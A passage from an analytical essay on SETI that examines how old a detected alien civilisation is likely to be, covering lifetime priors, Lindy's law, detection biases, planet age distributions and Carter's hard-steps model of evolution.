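The fourfold figure depends much more on the assumptions. In the galaxy where 99% of civilisations die young, the longest-lived 1% make up 99% of those we could meet. Kipping and colleagues describe their cut-off of 9.43 as conservative, since it leaves essentially no civilisations that last millions of years.

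### Is detection proportional to lifetime?

Step 5 holds only if a civilisation stays detectable for as long as it lives. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* describes a "communication window" that opens when a civilisation develops the necessary technology. If the civilisation later moves on to something else, the window may close long before the civilisation ends.

Suppose every civilisation in the earlier example becomes undetectable 1,000 years after building its first radio. About 100 long-lived civilisations would still exist at any time, but we could detect almost none of them. On average, we could detect 0.99 short-lived civilisations and 0.01 long-lived ones, with a mean age of 500 years. Long-lived civilisations would still be overrepresented among those that exist, but not among those we can detect.

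Kipping and colleagues answer that a civilisation nobody can detect is extinct for their purposes, so L should mean the time for which it is detectable. This definition is consistent, but it weakens the case for step 1, because the lifetimes of fossil families are not evidence of how long a civilisation remains visible. They also argue that going dark would take a large, deliberate effort, because mining in space, satellites, waste heat and pollution would all reveal a civilisation. If older civilisations build more powerful beacons or larger structures, the chance of detection would rise more than in proportion to lifetime, and the bias would be stronger than in the model. The bias would reverse only if long-lived civilisations were less likely than short-lived ones to be detected over their whole lives.

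I think the argument about waste heat and pollution is reasonable for our next few centuries. It is much less convincing for million-year-old civilisations, which dominate the average.

### How the cut-off sets the size of the lead

Under the model, the expected age of a detected civilisation is about τ_max/3 when the cut-off is large. Because our survival so far hardly distinguishes between long lifetimes, the probabilities for τ above a few times our age are almost the same as the prior, which is proportional to τ^(−1/2). The average of τ under that prior is

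(∫ τ^(1/2) dτ) / (∫ τ^(−1/2) dτ) = (2/3 τ_max^(3/2)) / (2 τ_max^(1/2)) = τ_max/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to τ_max. If we double the cut-off, the expected age doubles too, although we have learned nothing new about civilisations.

The prior itself also has a problem. Kipping and colleagues say they used Jeffreys's general method for constructing priors, which takes the square root of a quantity called the Fisher information. For the mean of an exponential distribution, the Fisher information is 1/τ², so the method gives 1/τ, the same form as the prior that Gott used for lifetimes. The published τ^(−1/2) looks like a slip, and it puts far more weight on long lifetimes. With our age set at 100 years, the model gives these ages for a detected civilisation:

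| Cut-off on the mean lifetime | Mean age, published prior | Median age, published prior | Median age, 1/τ prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 943 years | 470 years | 260 years | 190 years |
| 100,000 years | 35,000 years | 14,000 years | 2,300 years |
| 10 million years | 3.4 million years | 1.2 million years | 24,000 years |
| 10 billion years | 3.3 billion years | 1.2 billion years | 750,000 years |

The last row isn't physically realistic, since no galaxy has been in a steady state for that long. But it shows that our own survival does little to limit the answer, because changing only the prior moves the median from over a billion years to under a million.

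The claim that the other civilisation would probably be older depends much less on the choice of prior. With the 1/τ prior, the cut-off has to be about 3.3 times our age instead of 2.7, which is still a very weak requirement.

The model also ignores that a detection is itself evidence for a long average lifetime. If civilisations start at the same rate whatever their average lifetime, a longer average means that more of them exist at any given time. When civilisations are rare enough that the chance of detecting one is proportional to τ, we account for this by multiplying the probability of each τ by τ. With the published prior, this raises the expected age from about a third of the cut-off to about three fifths, so the expected age still depends on where we put the cut-off.

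## What the lead owes to the lifetime distribution and to our own place in it

In their contact inequality model, Kipping and colleagues assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution and used humanity only as proof that a civilisation can last as long as ours has. Other lifetime distributions can remove most of the expected lead, and treating humanity as a random draw can remove all of it.

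### Lindy's law and power-law lifetimes

If lifetimes are exponential, a civilisation's age doesn't help us predict how long it has left. Many things don't have exponential lifetimes. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called this pattern Lindy's law, after a deli in an anecdote about the length of comedians' careers.

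Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, separates several claims that share the name. The loosest is that expected remaining life increases with age. Two stricter ones are that the median remaining life always equals the age so far, and that the mean does. The two strict claims can't both be true of the same thing, because each implies a different power law, in which the probability density of a lifetime L is proportional to L^(−α) above some minimum. The median claim gives α = 2, which corresponds to Gott's rule, and the mean claim gives α = 3. (Ord's exponents are one lower because he works with the chance of outlasting L.) If α is 2, a tenth of the civilisations that last 100 years reach 1,000, and if α is 3, a hundredth do.

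A power law can appear even if no civilisation gets any safer with age. Suppose each civilisation has its own constant yearly risk of ending, and these risks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The riskiest tend to end first, so the average risk among the survivors falls. Ord shows that lifetimes then approach a power law with α = 2. If each civilisation's risk is instead proportional to t^β, where t is its age, the exponent becomes 2 + β. So α is more than 2 if the risk rises with age, and less than 2 if it falls.

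The power law holds at long lifetimes only if some civilisations have risks very close to zero. If every civilisation had at least a one in a million chance of ending each year, the power law would give way to an exponential decline after about a million years. Lindy's law also fails if the risk grows exponentially with age, as it does for elderly humans. Someone who expects dangerous technology to improve exponentially, with no matching improvement in safety, should therefore not expect civilisations to follow Lindy's law.

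### When detection stops favouring the old

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) works out what power-law lifetimes imply about the first signal we detect. Balbi and Grimaldi argue that among signals that need a continuing supply of energy, such as a radio beacon, long-lasting ones should be rarer because they take more energy to run. In their model, emissions last between one year and a billion years, start at a constant rate over the 10 billion years of the galaxy's history, and come from emitters distributed like the stars in its disc. We can detect an emission if its signal is passing the Earth now.

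As in any steady state, an emission's chance of being detectable is proportional to how long it lasts. Whether the long ones win depends on how quickly they become rare. If α is 1.5, emissions that last ten times as long are about a third as common per tenfold range of durations, but each is ten times as likely to be passing us now. The longer range therefore supplies about three times as many detections. If α is 2.5, the longer range has only a thirtieth as many emissions, and it supplies about a third as many detections. The two effects balance at α = 2. Balbi and Grimaldi's formula gives these durations:

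| α | 95% of all emissions last less than | Half of detected ones last less than | 95% of detected ones last less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million years | 500 million years | 950 million years |
| 1.5 | 400 years | 250 million years | 900 million years |
| 2 | 20 years | 32,000 years | 350 million years |
| 2.5 | 7 years | 4 years | 400 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 2 years | 20 years |

The selection effect is strongest when α is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, half of all emissions last less than four years, but half of those we could detect last more than 250 million years. The effect fades above 2, and at 3 a detected signal has a 95% probability of lasting less than 20 years in total. Balbi and Grimaldi conclude that the first signal we detect need not come from something very old.

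The 20 years should not be taken literally, because it is 20 times the shortest duration the model allows. With a minimum of 100 years, it would be 2,000. Our own case is a reason to doubt a minimum of one year, because with that minimum and α = 3, only one detected emission in 100 would last as long as our century of radio.

Suppose instead that no radio civilisation lasts less than 100 years and α is 3. In a steady state, half of existing civilisations would be more than 100 years old and only 5% more than 1,000. The other civilisation would be as likely to be behind us as ahead, and a lead of thousands of years would be unusual.

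The case for α being more than 2 is weaker than the calculation. Balbi and Grimaldi get it from the version of Lindy's law in which the *mean* remaining life is proportional to age. That version requires a finite mean, and an unlimited power law has one only if α is already more than 2. They note that the median version allows any α above 1. Their argument about energy requirements doesn't favour either version, because it implies only that long emissions are rarer than short ones, which is true for any α above 1. Ord's result suggests it would be more useful to ask whether a civilisation's risk of ending rises or falls as it ages, but nobody has evidence on that.

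Long durations remain possible even when α is slightly above 2. If an emission is expected to last another ten times its age, α is 2.1, and the 95% limit for a detected one is still about 50 million years.

The results also depend on when emissions started. Balbi and Grimaldi tried giving equal weight to every tenfold range of time since emissions started, which weakens the preference for long-lived emitters. But this puts 20% of all the emissions in the galaxy's history in the last 100 years, and there is no obvious reason why so many should have started when ours did. If emissions start at a steady rate and α is at least 2, about 10 billion must have occurred over the galaxy's history for us to expect one detectable signal. Balbi and Grimaldi consider this rate of about one a year high, but no higher than that of some natural events, such as novae.

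### Long-lived relics and loud endings

A technosignature, meaning any detectable trace of technology, can last longer than the society that made it. Balbi and Ćirković (2021) distinguish the two lifetimes in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*. Humanity has been detectable by radio for only a century, but the Voyager probes could last for millions of years even if we don't. A beacon in a stable orbit could also outlive its builders.

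Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years of the Earth, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of duration up to a billion years. The ones we could detect had a median age of over 100 million years, and very few lasted less than a million years. The result held when they changed the distribution of starting times and when they gave equal weight to every year of duration. They conclude that any technosignature we can detect now has probably lasted for a million years or more, whatever the underlying distribution. That conclusion is too general, because the two duration distributions they tested are power laws with α = 1 (equal weight per order of magnitude) and α = 0 (equal weight per year), and long-lived technosignatures dominate detections in both. Balbi's later paper with Grimaldi gives the exceptions.

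Balbi and Ćirković's point about rare long-lived cases is much stronger. If technosignatures last 1,000 years each, about 10 million must have existed within 1,000 light years for us to expect one detectable there now. That is roughly one for every star system in that volume. If each lasted a billion years, ten would be enough. They also simulated technosignatures whose risk of ending rises for the first 1,000 years, stays constant until 10,000 and then falls. The median duration was only about 800 years, but more than 1% lasted over a million. This distribution is much like the one in the galaxy where 99% of civilisations die young, and with it we would expect one technosignature now if about 30,000 had existed in the whole history of that volume.

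Relics change what it means for the other civilisation to be ahead of us. If civilisations lasted 1,000 years and each left a relic that lasted a billion, there would be a million detectable relics for every living civilisation. The first thing we found would be very old, even though its makers had survived for only 1,000 years. Lacki argues for searching for such relics because, if civilisations are brief, the nearest living one could be on the other side of the galaxy. Kipping and colleagues deliberately exclude relics because a dead civilisation can't exchange messages with us.

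Rapid progress could also make a living civilisation undetectable. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) calculates how long a civilisation stays detectable by dividing the logarithm of the range of technology we can detect by the growth rate of the civilisation's technology. At 14% a year, which the paper associates with AI-driven growth, this gives about 100 years, and at 100% a year or more it gives under 20. Because of the logarithm, even a very wide range adds little time. If this applied to every civilisation, those we detected would all be at about the same stage, and their lifetimes would hardly matter. The argument would fail for any civilisation whose waste heat or large structures lasted longer than the calculated time.

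Which civilisation we detect first can depend more on how loud it is than on how long it lasts. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, predicts that the first one we detect will be unusually loud, and possibly unstable or dying. He bases this on the history of astronomy, in which early discoveries were often unusual examples. Giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye but less than 1% of all stars. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, but only eight of the 6,052 known by December 2025 do.

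In his toy model, all civilisations live equally long and some go through a loud phase. If a source is 100 times as bright, we can see it ten times as far away, so it is detectable in a volume 1,000 times as large. In general, the number of detectable sources grows as brightness to the power 3/2. If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, the loud ones dominate detections once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet ones. For a civilisation that lasts 10,000 years, a millionth of the time is about four days, and reaching that brightness would mean releasing 1% of its lifetime energy output in those days.

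That 1% assumes every civilisation goes loud. If one in ten does, the same formula raises the required share to nearly 5% of the energy a loud civilisation ever emits, and if one in a thousand does, to all of it. So the hypothesis works only if loud endings are fairly common as well as bright, and Kipping doesn't estimate how common they are. His example of the brightest thing we could do is a global nuclear war.

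If loud endings did dominate, the length bias would go away. Suppose every civilisation ends in an outburst of the same length and brightness, and we detect nothing else. A civilisation that lasted 1,000 years would then be as likely to be noticed as one that lasted 10 million, so the first one we detected would be a random pick from all the civilisations that ever live, seen at its end. In the galaxy where 99% die young, it would almost certainly be one that had lasted 1,000 years.

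### Humanity as one of the draws

All of these models treat the other civilisation, but not ours, as a random draw. In the contact inequality model, humanity enters only through the chance of surviving to our age A, which is e^(−A/τ) for a mean lifetime τ.

Suppose we treat humanity like the other civilisation, as a random existing civilisation observed at a random moment. Kipping and colleagues do not calculate what follows from this, but their assumptions are enough to do so.

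1. Among existing civilisations, the probability density of a lifetime L is L × e^(−L/τ)/τ², because longer-lived ones are over-represented.
2. An existing civilisation with lifetime L is equally likely to be at any age up to L. Averaging over all lifetimes longer than A, the probability density of finding one at age A is e^(−A/τ)/τ.
3. This is the original likelihood multiplied by 1/τ. With a prior proportional to 1/τ, the posterior for τ is A × e^(−A/τ)/τ², which adds up to one without any cut-off.
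4. For a given τ, the chance that another existing civilisation is more than k times our age is e^(−kA/τ).
5. Averaging step 4 over the posterior in step 3 gives 1/(1+k).

The chance that the other civilisation is older than us (k = 1) is therefore one half, and the chance that it is more than ten times our age is one in 11. If our age is 100 years, the chance that it is over a million years old is about one in 10,000. The formula is the same as Gott's because, with exponential lifetimes, another civilisation's age and our own remaining time have the same distribution.

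The even odds come from the symmetry between two random picks from the same set. Learning that one of the two civilisations is 100 years old would change them only if you had some idea whether 100 years is old for a civilisation, and under the 1/τ prior you have none. Replacing the exponential distribution with another shape whose overall scale is equally unknown would change the odds of a large lead, but not the even odds. Length-biased sampling still occurs, but it affects us as much as them.

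The choice of prior also matters here. With the published prior, τ^(−1/2), the other civilisation would still have a 71% chance of being older even if humanity were a random draw. As noted above, the published form looks like a slip. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives 1/θ as the Jeffreys prior for any parameter θ that sets a distribution's scale, and *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) uses the exponential distribution as its example. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) has a prior with the square root, but for the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events, not waiting times. In the contact inequality model, the corrected prior, 1/τ, moves the most probable mean lifetime from twice our age to our age.

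Our unfinished lifetime adds a further complication. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) gives a separate Jeffreys prior for tests that stop at a fixed time, when some items haven't failed yet. For an exponential distribution watched for a time A, the Fisher information is (1 − e^(−A/τ))/τ², and its square root falls off as τ^(−3/2) when τ is large. This prior favours short lifetimes much more strongly. It is also an odd way to describe ignorance about aliens, since it depends on how long we have been around.

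With our age at 100 years and a cut-off of 10 million years on the mean lifetime, the options compare like this:

| How humanity enters | Prior on τ | Chance the other is older | Its median age | Chance it is over a million years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has survived so far | τ^(−1/2), as published | 99.8% | 1.2 million years | 54% |
| Has survived so far | 1/τ | 94% | 24,000 years | 17% |
| Has survived so far | Jeffreys prior for an unfinished lifetime | 74% | 360 years | 0.7% |
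| Random existing civilisation | 1/τ | 50% | 100 years | 0.01% |

The same single fact, a civilisation that is 100 years old and still going, is compatible with every row.

Kipping and colleagues do assume that humanity is typical when they choose the cut-off that puts us at the median age of all civilisations. If they had put us at the median age of the *existing* civilisations instead, the cut-off would have been about 2.7, and the other civilisation would, by construction, have been equally likely to be younger or older than us.

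### Whether our youth is evidence

If long-lived civilisations dominate at any given moment, a typical existing civilisation is more than a century old. So either most lifetimes are short or we, at about a century old, are untypical.

Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, takes the first option. He assumes that our age, about 100 years since we developed electronics, falls within the middle 95% of the ages of all existing technological species. If ages were spread evenly up to a billion years, we would be among the youngest ten-millionth. For an even spread to keep us in the middle 95%, the maximum age can be no more than 4,000 years. With a roughly bell-shaped distribution, he gets an upper limit of around 500 years. He concludes that the typical technological species dies out soon after it develops modern technology.

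Whitmire also argues that the extinction usually extends to the planet's biosphere. Otherwise later species could develop technology on the same planet, and it would be unusual to be the first, as we are. But we would also expect to be first if the first species typically survived and prevented any successors. Whitmire sets that possibility aside because our civilisation is young, so this second argument adds no independent support for short lifetimes.

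In the galaxy where 99% of civilisations die young, a random existing civilisation has a 0.1% chance of being as young as ours. Without the long-lived 1%, the chance would be 10%. Our age would then favour the galaxy without long-lived civilisations by about 100 to 1, which would overwhelm most people's reasons for expecting some civilisations to last.

Whitmire accepts that a selection effect puts us partly in the position of Gott's wedding guests. A species that will survive for a billion years would make the same argument at our age and get the same wrong answer. In a follow-up, Whitmire (2018) replies that this objection narrows the reference class to young species. We are certain to be typical of young species, but that tells us nothing, and he thinks it is better to assume that we are also typical of all species. He compares us to a college student who learns this kind of reasoning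 and applies it to their own age. The student belongs to a narrow age group, but 20 is also an ordinary age for a human.

The student analogy assumes its conclusion. Twenty is an ordinary age for a person because people live to about 80. Whitmire admits that the argument would fail for infants, and whether a century-old civilisation is more like a student or an infant depends on how long civilisations last.

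The objection isn't decisive either. A civilisation that lasted a million years could ask the question again at any time, so if we were a random instance of asking it, we would still expect to find ourselves in an old civilisation. Our youth stops being evidence only if we take as given that we are asking for the first time, which every civilisation does when it is young. Applying the self-indication assumption to civilisations has the same effect, because the two galaxies contain the same average number of civilisations under 100 years old.

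We could not have detected anyone before we had radio telescopes, so if we first detect another civilisation in the next few decades, we will have been a radio civilisation for about a century, whether such civilisations typically last 500 years or 50 million. That is a reason to treat only the other civilisation as a random draw, as Kipping and colleagues did. The other civilisation would then probably be older than ours, although with the Jeffreys prior for an unfinished lifetime the chance is only about three in four and the median lead is under 300 years.

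## How much older other planets are, and what that says about their inhabitants

We can infer so little about how long civilisations last from the age of our own that another civilisation's expected lead over us can be anywhere from a few hundred years to billions. Some astronomers start instead from when planets formed, which they can measure much better. Most planets like the Earth are older than it is, so civilisations on them may have had a long head start.

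### The ages of Earth-like planets

The best-known estimate comes from Lineweaver's 2001 paper, *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*. It combines the rate at which stars have formed throughout the universe's history with an estimate of the share that could have planets like ours. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars make and scatter, so the earliest stars had too little of them. But stars rich in heavy elements are more likely to have a "hot Jupiter", a giant planet that has moved in close to its star and probably destroyed any Earth-like planet in its path. Lineweaver assumed that a star's chance of forming Earth-like planets rises in proportion to its heavy elements, and used 32 stars known to have such giants to estimate the chance that these planets are destroyed.

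He estimates that the average Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star is 6.4 billion years old, give or take 0.9 billion, which makes it 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. About 74% of these planets are older than ours, and about two thirds are between 3.3 and 9.3 billion years old. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Choices* (2026) still uses the figure, which it mistakenly calls a median, to suggest that another civilisation might have a head start of two billion years.

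Later estimates are broadly similar. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives a mean age of about 7 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars in our part of the universe, and 8 billion for those around red dwarfs. In *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, Behroozi and Peeples (2015) find that the Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that exist today.

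Behroozi and Peeples warn that this 80% mostly reflects how long we took to evolve. At its present rate, the Milky Way would need about 20 billion years to double its stars, so it added only about a fifth of today's total in the 4.6 billion years we took to evolve. A species that evolved much more slowly would find that its own planet had formed early. Earth also formed earlier than most planets if we include those that have yet to form.

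These are the ages of planets today, but we see distant ones as they were when their light left them. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* gives a mean age of only 1.7 billion years for the planets whose light is reaching us now. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, estimate that this group includes about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, of which about one in 100 is habitable. So a search of very distant galaxies would cover a huge number of planets, but we would see most of them at an age when the Earth had only microbes.

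In a student project, *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way*, Legassick (2015) simulated our galaxy to find Sun-like stars that might host intelligent life. He kept those that had enough heavy elements, had escaped nearby supernovae (exploding stars) and were at least 3.8 billion years old, which he took as the time complex life needs. About 77% of them were older than the Sun, and on average they were 2.4 billion years older. But at the Sun's distance from the galactic centre, where our nearest neighbours are, the average difference was only 240 million years.

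Legassick describes faults in his model. It produced far too many supernovae of one type, and he corrected their number by hand because he couldn't find the error. The age limit also raises the 77%, since it excludes most stars younger than the Sun. He concludes that other intelligent life would be far more advanced than we are if it evolves at the same pace as it did here, which he calls "an unlikely but necessary condition".

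### From planets to civilisations

In *How Old is ET?*, Norris uses the same condition. He supposes that Sun-like stars have formed at a constant rate for 10 billion years, that a civilisation takes about 5 billion years to appear, and that it can last as long as its star. On these assumptions, civilisations have been starting at a constant rate for the past 5 billion years, and nearly all of them still exist. Norris gives their median age as 1.7 billion years. After considering supernovae and other cosmic explosions, he concludes that a civilisation we detect is likely to be about a billion years ahead of us, with less than a one in 1,000 chance that it is under a million years ahead.

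The median doesn't follow from his assumptions. If civilisations have started at a constant rate for 5 billion years and none has ended, half of them are more than 2.5 billion years old. A figure of 1.7 billion years would be the *mean* age if the rate had risen steadily from zero.

Dave Moore seems to make the same mistake in an article about his 2010 paper *Lost in Time and Lost in Space*. He assumes that civilisations began to arise four billion years ago, and writes that their median age is always about a third of the age of the oldest. If civilisations arise at a constant rate, the median is half the age of the oldest. If the rate climbed steadily from zero, the mean would be a third of that age and the median 29%.

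Moore is right that the median doesn't depend on how many civilisations there are. He is also right that near-equals would be very rare. If none ever ended, only about one in four million would be less than 1,000 years old, so a galaxy would need millions of civilisations before we could expect to find one near our age. (Moore's own figure is about a million.)

These arguments have a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because assuming that every planet takes exactly as long as the Earth to produce a civilisation guarantees that all the others are older than ours. Planets younger than the Earth would not have produced one yet, and any older planet that succeeded would have done so before us. The planets' ages only determine how much older the other civilisations are.

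In *The SETI Debate*, Sagan assumed that civilisations take longer to arise on some planets than on others. He imagined one curve for the chance that a planet has produced a technical civilisation by a given age, about 50% by 5 billion years and close to 100% by 10 billion, and another for the ages of Sun-like stars. Combining them, he concluded that we would most likely hear from a civilisation considerably more advanced than ours. He gave no figure for its age, but we can get one by treating his first curve as a straight line and spreading the stars' ages evenly up to 10 billion years. If no civilisation ever ends, the median one is then 2.9 billion years old.

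The ages of civilisations depend heavily on how likely they are to destroy themselves. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) simulated the Milky Way repeatedly, changing only the chance of self-destruction. With the chance set to zero, civilisations were up to 10 billion years old. At 0.001, the oldest was 2.5 billion years old. At 0.1, none was older than 60 million years, and most were under 10 million.

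### Carter's hard steps

Sagan's first curve was a guess. The physicist Brandon Carter published a theory of its shape in 1983. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning before disputing it. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years, and we appeared after about 5 billion. Carter saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so the time that intelligence typically needs could be anything.

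- If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth.
- If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence.
- If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to do so late.

Carter proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps, transitions so unlikely that the expected wait for each is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Whether a step counts as hard depends on the time available. Carter (2007), *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

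Suppose a planet is habitable for a window of length T, and intelligence needs n hard steps in order.

1. If a step takes a years on average, and a is much longer than T, the chance that it happens within t years is about t/a.
2. Each step contributes a factor of t, so the chance of completing all n by time t is proportional to tⁿ. The difficulty of the steps and the need to take them in order affect only the constant in front.
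3. Among planets that succeed within the window, the share that have done so by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ.
4. The average completion time is T × n/(n+1).
5. On average, the steps divide the window into n+1 equal parts, however much their difficulty differs.

Surprisingly, on planets where both happened, a step that normally takes a trillion years takes about as long on average as one that normally takes 50 billion, because both had to happen very quickly to fit into the window. The steps fall along the window like n darts thrown at random, with the last one marking the arrival of intelligence.

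Biologists use the same model for cancer. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note that a human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and that the timing of the disease follows the predicted power law. They also show that fixed delays and easy steps leave the formula unchanged except for a shorter window.

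The number of steps is much less certain. The equal-spacing rule implies that the time the Earth has left should be about T/(n+1). Carter first assumed that we had another 5 billion years, which implied one or two steps. He raised the estimate to between four and eight after later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the time remaining, but 12.5 from how quickly life appeared once the Earth was habitable. Popular candidates for the steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues find that these came about 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to what the model predicts for five steps.

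### Two identical planets

If two identical planets form at the same time, each with a window of 5.5 billion years and five hard steps, and both complete all the steps in time, their completion times average 4.6 billion years, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion. The average gap between them is 830 million years.

Let f(t) = 5t⁴/T⁵ be the probability density of completing at time t. When d is small, the chance that the two planets finish within d years of each other is about 2d × ∫f² dt = 2d × 25/(9T).

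| Gap between the two civilisations' starts | Chance |
|---|---|
| Under 100 years | 1 in 10 million |
| Under 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Under 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Under 100 million years | 1 in 10 |

Sagan did not expect civilisations on different worlds to evolve in step. On this model, even civilisations on identical worlds would arise hundreds of millions of years apart. Real planets form at different times, which makes it even less likely that two civilisations would arise at nearly the same time.

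The table doesn't show which civilisation is ahead. If we are one of the two and finished at 4.6 billion years, the chance that the other has already finished is (4.6/5.5)⁵, or 41%. If it has, it did so 770 million years ago on average. The 41% assumes that the other civilisation succeeds at some point. Without that assumption, the chance would be tiny.

An early start also doesn't guarantee a meeting. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the biologist Mayr tells a fable about aliens who signal to the Earth for a billion years, get no reply and give up in 1900. If every civilisation lasted 10,000 years, the civilisations on our two planets would overlap only if they started within 10,000 years of each other. In that one in 100,000 case, they would be almost the same age. If civilisations lasted billions of years, they would usually overlap, and one would usually be far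 ahead.

### What hard steps do to the estimated lead

For Sun-like stars, the hard-steps model supports Norris's assumption better than one might expect. Planets that complete the steps do so at 4.6 billion years, give or take 0.8 billion, a small spread compared with the differences in the planets' ages. If no civilisation ever ends, adding this spread to Norris's model of the galaxy raises the median age of civilisations only from 2.5 to 2.7 billion years.

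Norris's assumption about when civilisations end makes more difference. He let a civilisation last until its star dies, about 5 billion years after the civilisation starts, but the Earth probably has only about a billion habitable years left. If civilisations end when their planets become uninhabitable, the steady-state formula gives existing civilisations a mean age of T/(n+2), or 790 million years. A civilisation much older than that would usually have had to leave its planet or find a way to keep it habitable.

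Red dwarfs are different because their planets could stay habitable for much longer. Under the hard-steps model with n steps, a civilisation on a planet of age t that is still habitable appeared t/(n+1) years ago on average. With five steps and a planet 8 billion years old, that is 1.3 billion years. Norris's method would subtract the Earth's 4.6 billion years from 8 billion, giving 3.4 billion. The hard-steps figure is lower because, in that model, civilisations tend to appear later on planets that have had more time.

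### If the steps were not hard

Mills and colleagues argue that there may be no hard steps. The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once, but one other explanation they give is that it happened several times and only one lineage survived. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis by absorbing free-living bacteria only once. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done the same thing independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably never have found out.

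Alternatively, the first success may have prevented later ones. The first oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals had fully evolved the same chemistry. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life first arose.

If the steps were easy, something else must explain why we took 4.6 billion years to appear. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth could not support us for the first 91% of its history. Its air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of its history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. They estimate that people need more than half of today's level to live permanently, and that open fires need about 88%.

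In 2007 Carter thought living things had produced the rise in oxygen, so it was either one of the hard steps or a result of one. He added that if we treated it as an outside delay, the window would shrink and the number of hard steps would fall back to one or two. Mills and colleagues accept that the rise in oxygen might have been unlikely, which would replace a biological hard step with a geological one. They say they have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model but have not falsified it.

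Their alternative would make civilisations much more common. To see whether it would also make them arise at similar times, we can compare three versions, again for two identical planets that both produce civilisations. In the second, oxygen opens a window of 1.4 billion years and only one hard step remains. In the third, geology fixes the date to within about 1%, with a bell-shaped spread.

| What sets the date | Standard deviation | Chance of starting within 10,000 years of each other |
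|---|---|---|
| Five hard steps in 5.5 billion years | 800 million years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Oxygen, then one hard step in 1.4 billion years | 400 million years | 1 in 70,000 |
| Geology alone, to within 1% | 46 million years | 1 in 8,000 |

None of the three overturns Sagan's conclusion. For two civilisations to be within 10,000 years of each other, the timing of events on their planets would have to match to about two parts in a million, and nobody has suggested that geology is that regular.

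The lead could be very different, though. If geology sets the pace, a planet with a longer window doesn't take longer to produce a civilisation, so the 3.4-billion-year estimate for an old red dwarf planet becomes reasonable again. The Earth's pace might also be unusual. Mills and colleagues point out that oxygen could build up faster on some planets and more slowly, or never, on others. If a planet as old as ours had reached today's oxygen level after 2 billion years instead of 4.2 billion, and evolution had then taken as long as it did here, its civilisation would be 2.2 billion years ahead of us.

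Telescopes may be able to test this. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to be common on Earth-like planets, perhaps in amounts that depend on the planet's age. If the origin of life or of photosynthesis was hard, oxygen should be rare on planets of any age. A large enough sample of planets with known ages would also show how much the timing varies between planets, which we can only guess from the Earth.

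## Whether humanity is early in cosmic history

Estimates that put other civilisations billions of years ahead of us are based on the planets that exist today. Behroozi and Peeples found that about 80% of those similar to the Earth are older than it. But they also expect the universe to form more than ten times as many planets as it has so far. Among all the planets that will ever form, the Earth is in roughly the first 8%, and a civilisation picked at random from the whole history of the universe would probably start long after ours.

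### The trillions of years to come

Counting habitable time instead of planets makes us look even earlier. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated how the number of habitable planets changes over cosmic history. They combined the star formation rate, which they expect to dwindle over the next 50 billion years or so as galaxies run out of gas, with the mix of star masses and how long stars of each mass last. A star with a quarter of the Sun's mass lasts about a trillion years, and the smallest stars, with 8% of its mass, last about 10 trillion. The calculation assumes that every star has the same chance of having a habitable planet, and that every habitable planet has the same chance of life at any given time.

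On these assumptions, life is most likely about 10 trillion years from now, around stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass, and only about 0.1% of the total probability falls before the present. That is close to the ratio of the universe's age to the lifetime of the smallest stars (0.14%), so the result depends almost entirely on whether those stars can support life. If only stars of about the Sun's mass can, we live at the most likely time. Including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass makes the most likely time a hundred times later. Loeb and colleagues think a more realistic model would make us look even earlier, because life probably takes a while to start and older planets may have more inhabitants.

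We can also ask why our Sun is yellow when most stars are red dwarfs. Kipping calls this the Red Sky paradox in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), and estimates that humanity is a 1-in-100 outlier unless something makes red dwarfs less suitable. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017) apply the self-sampling assumption to the same question in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star instead of a red star?* Their reference class is everyone who could understand modern scholarship if taught it. They estimate how these observers are divided between types of star by multiplying the number of stars of each type by the width of the zone where a planet could have liquid water and by the star's lifetime.

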